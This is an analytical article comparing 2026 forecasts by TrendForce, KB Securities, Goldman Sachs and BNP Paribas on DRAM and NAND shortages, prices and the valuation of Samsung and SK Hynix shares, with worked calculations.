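IT之家 also reported that total NAND demand would fall in 2027, but TrendForce probably meant that demand would be lower than it had previously expected. A fall in bits from 2026 would contradict the revenue forecast. Revenue could grow 29 percent only if the average price rose by more than 29 percent, but the price was forecast to fall from a level just 26 percent above the 2026 average.

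The same calculation gives a less dramatic result for DRAM. On TrendForce's price path, conventional DRAM costs about 45 percent more on average in 2027 than in 2026, so revenue growth of 69 percent implies about 16 percent more bits. Bit growth could be lower if HBM prices rise faster, or higher because long-term agreements with price ceilings limit what makers receive.

TrendForce's price range for HBM4 in 2027, $3 to $5.50 per gigabit, is a reason to expect somewhat more conventional DRAM than KB Securities did. If HBM4 takes three times as much wafer per bit, a wafer of HBM4 sold at the top price earns only as much as a wafer of conventional DRAM sold at $1.83 per gigabit. An 8-gigabit DDR4 chip averaged about $24 in July, or $3 per gigabit, and the spot price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip in late November was $60.33, or $3.77 per gigabit. Contract prices for DDR5 are probably lower, but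 unless they are less than half the spot price, makers have little reason to give HBM more wafers than they have already promised.

### High prices in a continuing shortage

TrendForce expected DRAM to remain short throughout 2027 and prices to level off in the second half. Prices can level off during a shortage because they stop rising once the shortage stops getting worse. Suppose buyers want 150 units at the 2025 price but makers produce only 100, and a fivefold price increase cuts orders to 105. If supply and demand then both grow 20 percent, the shortage stays at 4.8 percent and the price stays level. Buyers priced out of the market, such as makers of cheap phones, still go without the memory they would have bought in 2025.

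Price ceilings in long-term agreements can hide part of a worsening shortage. If 40 percent of a maker's sales are at their ceiling and its average price rises 3 percent, customers without a ceiling pay 5 percent more. But spot prices have no ceiling, and they were not rising either. In late November an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip cost $42.71 on the spot market, almost the same as in mid-August, and both DDR4 and DDR5 had fallen just under 1 percent since the previous quotation. Spot trading was thin, but a rapidly worsening shortage should have pushed these prices up.

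On 27 November, TrendForce published two scenarios for when conventional DRAM contract prices would begin to fall, as reported in GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026). Prices would first fall in the first quarter of 2028 in the central scenario, or in the fourth quarter of 2027 in the weaker one, after server purchases slow more sharply and as companies throughout the supply chain use up their stocks.

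Most of the reasons for the weaker scenario come from outside the memory industry. According to 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026), companies in the supply chain were reviewing their plans for 2027 and 2028 because changes in US policy might affect the pace of data-centre construction. They also thought Nvidia might change how it finances neoclouds, cloud companies that specialise in AI computing. International tensions could affect where advanced chips go and who can rent computing power. TrendForce said DRAM purchasing had slowed slightly as a result, but it could not yet tell how much demand would weaken.

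Kim Yong-kwan, who heads strategy at Samsung's chip division, played down the risk from neoclouds at an investor conference in Singapore on 18 November. He said they made up only about 8 percent of the market, as 권 reported. Their share is small next to that of the hyperscalers, but it is well above the 1–2 percent shortage TrendForce estimated. If neoclouds account for 8 percent of DRAM demand and cut their purchases by a quarter, total demand would fall by 2 percent, enough to close that gap.

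The technology press overstated how much the outlook had changed. *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* (Morales, 2026) contrasted TrendForce's forecast with the makers' statements, although TrendForce was predicting when prices would start to fall and the makers were predicting when supply would catch up with demand. TrendForce's forecast conflicts most clearly with that of SK Hynix, which expected the shortage to last until 2030. Samsung's forecast of a shortage through 2028 differs from TrendForce's central scenario by about a year at most.

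TechRadar relayed the warning of a historic shortage in September. Its later article *Memory prices could start to fall in 2028* reported an analyst's prediction of a possible return to "pre-AI pricing", but cautioned in its headline against getting carried away. The caution is justified. At the midpoints of TrendForce's forecast, conventional DRAM will cost roughly seven times as much at the end of 2027 as it did in the third quarter of 2025, so prices would have to fall about 85 percent to return fully. That is more than the 75 percent fall in the price of a common chip during the 2008 slump.

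### What the revision means for KB Securities' claims

The revision most weakens KB Securities' forecast for NAND flash, because Chinese buyers cut their orders just as makers were preparing to supply far more. Kim Dong-won's warning that memory products could run out is hard to defend for SSDs when distributors are trying to clear their stock.

For DRAM, TrendForce agreed that supply would stay short but expected much less pressure than KB Securities' forecast suggests, in which demand grows over 10 percentage points faster than supply. Prices give a rough way to compare the two forecasts. Suppose the market starts in balance, then supply grows 20 percent and demand at unchanged prices grows 30 percent. If each 10 percent price rise reduces purchases by 3 percent, an illustrative figure, the price would have to rise about 28 percent to bring orders back into line with supply. TrendForce's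 ranges add up to a rise of between 8 and 31 percent from the end of 2026 to the end of 2027, with a midpoint of 19 percent. KB Securities' growth gap is therefore consistent with TrendForce's forecast only near the top of that range.

| KB Securities' claim | After TrendForce's November forecasts |
|---|---|
| NAND demand grows over 10 points faster than supply | Contradicted, because TrendForce expects oversupply |
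| DRAM demand grows over 10 points faster than supply | Weakened, because price rises shrink towards zero |
| Tightest memory supply in history | Still possible for DRAM, very unlikely for memory as a whole |
| Memory takes 57 percent of AI investment | Weakened for NAND flash, still possible if DRAM and HBM prices rise enough |
| HBM4 uses three times the wafer capacity | Unaffected |
| Samsung and SK Hynix hold under ten days of stock | Unaffected for the makers, but some customers hold much more |

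The claim about memory's share of investment is difficult to judge from revenue alone. KB Securities forecast that hyperscalers would spend $741 billion on memory in 2027. That would be 47 percent of the total memory market in TrendForce's lowered forecast, which is more plausible than the 69 percent it would be in Gartner's smaller forecast. TrendForce forecast in August that memory would take 68 percent of cloud companies' capital spending, but it did so before the Chinese companies cut their orders.

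Kim Dong-won of KB Securities argued that hyperscalers would keep buying because AI had begun to earn money. That still fits the North American companies, which took up the DRAM their Chinese competitors gave up, but not the Chinese companies, which cut their orders partly because AI was slow to earn them money. The DRAM market now depends more on the North American buyers, and if they also cut their orders, there might be no other group large enough to take the chips.

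## Investors' doubts and KB Securities' replies

KB Securities' September report also recommended buying shares, and Kim Dong-won's top picks among chip companies were Samsung and SK Hynix. By his count both shares had fallen 38 percent from their highs in three months, and he expected "a powerful revaluation". But by 18 November they were 55 percent below their highs on average, according to 이데일리's *반토막 난 삼전닉스, 지금이 기회?* (2026). If both counts start from the same highs, someone who bought on the day of the report had lost about 27 percent by then.

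### What a price of three times earnings means

Kim Dong-won called the shares extremely undervalued because of their price-to-earnings ratio (P/E), which is the share price divided by a year's profit per share. KB calculated the ratio from its own profit forecasts for 2027. The published ratios for September differ. Financial News gave about 3 for both companies. Kyoungeun Kim also gave 3, but ended the same article with KB's estimates of 3.8 for Samsung and 3.5 for SK Hynix.

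| KB Securities report | Samsung | SK Hynix |
|---|---|---|
| 7 September, as quoted | about 3 | about 3 |
| 7 September, KB's estimates | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| 2 November | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 30 November | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The higher September figures fit the later ones better. Lee (2026) reported in *Samsung, SK hynix sell-off excessive as memory outlook stays strong* that Samsung's shares fell 23.9 percent and SK Hynix's 31.5 percent in seven trading sessions from 6 October, while analysts were raising their profit forecasts. Samsung's ratio could hardly have been 3 both before and after such a fall.

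In a cyclical industry, a P/E of 3 often means that investors expect profits to collapse. In most other industries it would be a bargain, because three years of profit would pay for the share. Suppose a share costs $30, and the company will earn and pay out $10 per share next year, $6 the year after and $2 in every later year. At a discount rate of 10 percent, those profits are worth $9.09, $4.96 and $16.53 today, or $30.58 in total. The $30 price is therefore close to fair, at 3 times next year's profit and 15 times long-run profit. If the long-run profit turns out to be $1, the share is worth about $22.

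Memory profits can shrink that fast because most of the recent gain came from prices. SK Hynix's operating costs in the third quarter of 2026 were only about a fifth of its revenue. If it sold the same chips for 20 percent less, its operating profit would fall 25 percent. At half the price, the profit would fall 63 percent, and at about a fifth of the price, it would be zero.

Two of the more pessimistic commentators made this argument in November. Lee Joo-wan, who had earlier valued Samsung's shares at 70,000 won and SK Hynix's at 200,000, said the companies' earnings depended more on rising prices than on growing production (Choi, 2026, *Samsung, SK hynix tumble as analysts split on chip outlook*). Jim Handy of the research firm Objective Analysis thought memory prices could eventually return to 2024 levels if hyperscalers cut their AI spending (Lee, 2026, *AI spending binge puts Samsung,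 SK at risk of memory price collapse*). At those prices, SK Hynix would earn little or nothing on conventional DRAM, except where long-term agreements set a minimum price.

A low P/E shows that investors either did not believe KB's profit forecast or did not expect such profits to last, not that the shares were cheap.

### The doubts before the November notes

Investors were already worried before KB published its September report. On 11 August, Wallstreetcn reported that several Korean brokerages had cut their target prices for the two shares, the largest by more than 30 percent, amid growing fears that the memory market had peaked. A target price is the price an analyst expects a share to reach, usually within a year.

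Choi (2026) reported in *Samsung, SK hynix slide 10% as AI data center fears spread* that Samsung and SK hynix shares fell by about 10 percent or more during trading on 6 November. American chip shares had dropped 12.25 percent overnight on concerns about delays in building AI data centres. Korean investors also feared that the Democrats' success in the US midterm elections would bring tighter regulation of the centres. 이 (2026) reported in *세미애널리시스, AI 칩·HBM 전망 대폭 하향...엔비디아 직격* on 17 November that SemiAnalysis had sharply lowered its forecasts for AI chips and HBM. The change was notable because SemiAnalysis had expected this memory boom to be bigger and longer than earlier ones.

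The investment banks focused on 2028. Shawn Kim of Morgan Stanley cut his targets on 9 November, warning that new factories would start up from late 2027 and could reduce profits from 2028, according to *"반도체 호시절도 내년까지"…삼전닉스 목표가 잇따라 낮춘 IB들* (김, 2026). Goldman Sachs followed on 22 November (some accounts give the 23rd).

| | Samsung | SK Hynix |
|---|---|---|
| KB Securities' target, 2 November | 600,000 won | 3,500,000 won |
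| Morgan Stanley's target, 9 November | 309,000 won (cut by 19%) | 1,600,000 won (cut by 38%) |
| Goldman Sachs' target, 22 November | 350,000 won (cut by 30%) | 2,000,000 won (cut by 43%) |
| Closing price, 23 November | 177,500 won | 1,085,000 won |

Even the reduced targets were well above the market price, and Goldman still recommended buying both stocks. KB's targets were more than three times the price.

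### What Goldman Sachs and BNP Paribas forecast

Like KB Securities, Goldman expected the DRAM market to tighten in 2027. It forecast a shortfall of 4.1 percent in 2026, 5.1 percent in 2027 and 1.2 percent in 2028, and called 2027 the tightest year in more than fifteen years, according to 陳 (2026), in *高盛：記憶體明年最缺 2028恐跌2成*. That comes close to Kim Dong-won's "tightest in history", though Goldman's comparison leaves out the booms of 1993 and 2010.

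The two firms disagree about how fast the shortage will grow. Goldman expected demand for DRAM bits to rise 24 percent in 2027. For the shortfall to go from 4.1 to 5.1 percent, supply must rise about 23 percent (1.24 × 0.949/0.959 − 1). The same calculation gives supply growth of 22 percent for 2028, which matches Goldman's published figure.

KB responded on 20 November to fears about falling spot prices by publishing its own growth forecasts. It expected DRAM demand to grow 25 percent in 2027 and supply 18 percent.

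| Forecast for DRAM in 2027 | Demand growth | Supply growth | Growth gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| KB Securities, September | not reported | not reported | over 10 points |
| KB Securities, 20 November | 25% | 18% | 7 points |
| Goldman Sachs, 22 November | 24% | about 23% | about 1 point |

KB had reduced its growth gap by at least three percentage points in ten weeks without becoming less confident about the shares. Its demand forecast is almost the same as Goldman's, so nearly all of the remaining difference between their growth gaps comes from their supply forecasts. Goldman expected the Chinese maker CXMT alone to ship 36 percent more bits in 2027. By Goldman's figures, 2027 could be the tightest year in more than fifteen years with a growth gap of only about one point, so the forecast of a historic shortage does not depend on KB's much larger gap.

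The firms were closer on prices. KB expected DRAM to cost 40 percent more on average in 2027 than in 2026, while Goldman expected increases of 31 percent for Samsung and 32 percent for SK Hynix. Goldman forecast that in 2028 prices would fall about 20 percent for conventional DRAM and NAND flash, and more than 20 percent for HBM of the same specification. It lowered its 2028 operating profit forecasts by 26 percent for Samsung and 23 percent for SK Hynix.

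BNP Paribas disputed the forecast for 2027. On 24 November its analyst Karl Ackerman downgraded Micron to neutral and cut his price target from $1,700 to $775. He thought supply and demand for DRAM and NAND flash could come close to balance by mid-2027, a year earlier than he had expected. 中财网's *巴黎银行警告内存周期提前见顶 下调美光至中性* (2026) gives his reasons: permit delays threatened cloud companies' expansion plans for 2028, Nvidia's newest platform used less HBM per system, and shipments of PCs and mobile devices would fall in both 2026 and 2027. He also expected new production capacity to open from 2027.

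The permit delays concern 2028, and most of the large new factories will produce little before late 2027. A balanced market by mid-2027 would therefore have to come mainly from weaker demand. Given Goldman's starting point and supply growth forecast, DRAM would be in balance for 2027 as a whole if demand grew about 18 percent instead of 24. Kim Dong-won himself forecast demand growth of 17 percent in July.

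Other firms also had doubts about 2027. EconoTimes' *GF Securities Lowers 2027 DRAM Price Forecast Amid Some China Order Cuts* (2026) reported that GF Securities, a Chinese brokerage, lowered its forecast after some Chinese customers cut orders. According to the article, the brokerage still expected DRAM to hold up better than NAND flash. *Bank warnt vor Überangebot* (2026) reported that a Chinese investment bank had warned that memory could be in oversupply as early as 2027.

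### What moved the shares

Micron's shares fell 11 percent on the day of the BNP downgrade. In Seoul the next day, Samsung fell 9.87 percent and SK Hynix more than 11 percent, 第一财经 reported. Both Korean stocks had risen after the Goldman note, though press accounts often mention it together with these falls. Prices given in *삼성전자·SK하이닉스 6%↓⋯하루 만에 반락* (성, 2026) imply that both gained almost 7 percent on 24 November, the day after Goldman's target cuts reached the Korean press. With that gain and the later fall combined, Samsung lost about 4 percent and SK Hynix about 5 percent.

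Han Ji-young of the brokerage Kiwoom Securities saw part of the American sell-off as profit-taking, because AI shares had just soared on the return of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The Philadelphia chip index, which covers far more than memory, fell 7.88 percent that day. BNP's note probably worsened the fall in memory shares but cannot account for all of it.

The same caution applies to good news. When KB published its next reply on 30 November, 金融界 linked the note to gains of about 4 to 7 percent for Micron, SK Hynix and SanDisk in US premarket trading. Korea's main share index had already risen 6.21 percent that day as a market stabilisation fund began receiving money, according to a headline on 이데일리's *D램·낸드도 수성 비상…“K반도체 골든타임 2~3년뿐”* (2026).

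### Three conditions for a glut

KB's note of 30 November dealt with the fears about 2028 and 2029. Kim Dong-won wrote that customers around the world were already securing chips for those years with prepayments and long-term agreements. He argued that a glut would require three things at once:

- AI capital spending slows.
- Growth in memory demand falls back.
- New production lines run at full capacity from 2028.

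A slowdown in AI spending, the first condition for a glut, would largely bring about the second, weaker memory demand. This makes all three conditions more likely to occur together than if they were independent. If each had an independent 50 percent chance, the chance of all three would be 12.5 percent. If instead a slowdown has a 50 percent chance, weaker demand follows it 90 percent of the time, and the factories have a 70 percent chance of opening on schedule, the chance of a glut is 31.5 percent. These probabilities are only illustrative.

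There is good evidence on AI spending for 2027 but little for 2028. Dell took $60.2 billion of new AI server orders in its latest quarter and had a backlog of $132.3 billion, just over two quarters of orders at that pace. Its chief operating officer expected memory supply to stay tight through 2027. However, Elon Musk warned on 21 November that delays in starting up data centres could leave the AI industry needing hundreds of billions of dollars in extra working capital, as 권 reported.

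In Goldman's main forecast, demand growth slows from 33 percent in 2026 to 24 percent in 2027 and 17 percent in 2028. Some buyers are also using less memory per product. Tesla cut the memory in its new driving computer from 32 to 24 gigabytes because of the price, although Musk added that the computer could not have made real use of more. KB pointed to a test that could lead to new demand for NAND flash. Nvidia and the Japanese maker Kioxia had tested an AI server rack with 144 flash drives, which gave its processors about 1.1 petabytes of additional storage, over 50 times the HBM in a Vera Rubin rack of 72 processors.

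On the third condition, 권 reported Samsung's argument that investment in 2027 will add little to output in 2028. Output could still grow that year from factories that makers began earlier. KB itself wrote in October 2025 that there would be no meaningful new capacity until Samsung's P5 and SK Hynix's Yongin site opened in 2028, according to *Samsung Electronics enters new phase of structural earnings growth* (2025). By that reasoning, supply should start to catch up in 2028.

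A surplus could appear even if new lines run below full capacity. If DRAM ends 2027 with Goldman's shortfall of 5.1 percent and supply grows 22 percent in 2028, there would be a surplus if demand grew by less than about 16 percent, which is only about one percentage point below Goldman's forecast. If demand did not grow, supply growth of 5.4 percent would be enough to close the shortfall.

Shareholders could lose money even without a glut. Goldman expected conventional DRAM prices to fall about 20 percent in 2028 even though supply would still be 1.2 percent short of demand. KB's three conditions are a better reply to the fear of a glut than to the fear of lower profits.

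### Whether buyers could renegotiate

Long-term agreements are KB's best argument. 박 (2026) reported in *"내년 물량 75% 벌써 찼다"…마이크론이 본 '메모리 품귀'의 끝* that some of Micron's agreements run until 2031, and that its chief executive said customers would not lightly break contracts that oblige them to pay. Goldman estimated that conventional DRAM prices would have to fall 32 to 54 percent below its main forecast over the next two years before customers had a real financial reason to default, according to 张 (2026) in *强劲的2027、审慎的2028*.

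Goldman's price path puts conventional DRAM in 2028 about 7 percent above its 2026 average price, so Goldman's threshold for default is a price 27 to 51 percent below that average. Prices would fall that far in a slump as deep as those of the 1990s or 2008, but not in an ordinary correction.

Customers could also ask for better terms well before they had reason to default, because a maker wants their other business. Suppose a customer must buy 1,000 chips at a minimum price of $45 and also buys 500 at the market price of $30. Each chip costs $15 to make. The customer offers to keep buying the extra 500 if the maker lowers the minimum to $40. If the maker agrees, it gives up $5,000 on the agreement and keeps $7,500 of profit on the other chips. In a shortage, the maker would refuse and sell the extra 500 to someone else, but in a glut it might have no other buyer.

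Even when buyers honor them, the agreements protect the makers' revenue more than they prevent a glut. A cloud company that has to take chips it does not need can resell them or stop buying elsewhere, which lowers prices for chips sold outside the agreements.

Goldman's stress tests are better evidence than the P/E for KB's claim that the shares were too cheap. Goldman calculated that share prices already reflected no growth in cloud companies' capital spending in 2028 and memory prices another 40 percent below its earlier forecast. In a severe downturn, Samsung's 2028 net profit would be 48 percent below the main forecast, and the shares would still cost only 4.7 times that profit. BNP's forecast also supports KB's claim, because BNP expected Micron's earnings to bottom out at $86 a share in 2029, and the closing price after the downgrade was $629.79, or 7.3 times that amount. Investors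 who sold at these prices either expected a worse slump than BNP did or wanted a large discount for the risk of one.

### The forecaster's incentives and record

Brokerages earn commissions when clients trade, and many also earn fees from companies that issue shares or bonds. Their analysts depend on access to company managers, who may be less helpful after a "sell" rating. These incentives make a "buy" rating weak evidence, though they don't prove that Kim Dong-won adjusted his figures. Goldman kept its "buy" ratings while cutting its targets by 30 and 43 percent. Pessimists also gain from attention. 김 notes that the Korean market calls Morgan Stanley's Shawn Kim the "grim reaper" of semiconductors.

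KB's advice on timing was poor in the second half of 2026. On 28 July it called fears about chip shares excessive and recommended buying (이데일리, 2026, *KB증권 "반도체 우려 과도…삼성전자·SK하이닉스 매수 적기"*). By 23 November, Samsung's shares were at their lowest since March and SK Hynix's at their lowest since April. On 2 November another KB analyst, Lee Chang-min, wrote that the shares had passed the point of greatest concern and would begin to recover in November or December (전, 2026, *KB증권 “11월부터 반등 시작”...삼성전자 60만원·SK하이닉스 350만원 제시*). By the end of November, Samsung's shares had fallen another 19 percent and SK Hynix's 17 percent, and KB again named both companies as top picks.

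KB's forecasts about the memory business were much better. In October 2025 it expected the shortage of HBM and other DRAM to last through 2027, and raised its forecast for Samsung's 2026 operating profit by 20 percent to 64 trillion won. It was right about the shortage in 2026, but its profit forecast was far too low. By March 2026 it expected 40 trillion won in the first quarter and 51 trillion in the second, according to Financial News' *Samsung to Reach 320,000 Won* (2026), which together exceeded its earlier forecast for the whole year. In the third quarter Samsung's chip division alone earned about 107 trillion won. KB's October 2025 share target of 130,000 won was also too low. Samsung closed at 177,500 won on 23 November, even after the autumn's losses.

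KB therefore recognised the shortage early and did not exaggerate it at the time. But its call was not unusual, because prices were already rising and both TrendForce and SK Hynix were forecasting tight supply. KB also greatly underestimated the boom, which is a reason to distrust precise figures such as its growth gap for 2027.

One correct forecast in a boom also does not show whether an analyst is skilled or just always optimistic. Suppose a skilled analyst recognises a coming shortage 80 percent of the time, while a permanent optimist predicts one every year. If the two types are equally common, an analyst who correctly predicted the shortage of 2026 has a 56 percent chance of being the optimist. Correctly forecasting a downturn would be far better evidence of skill.
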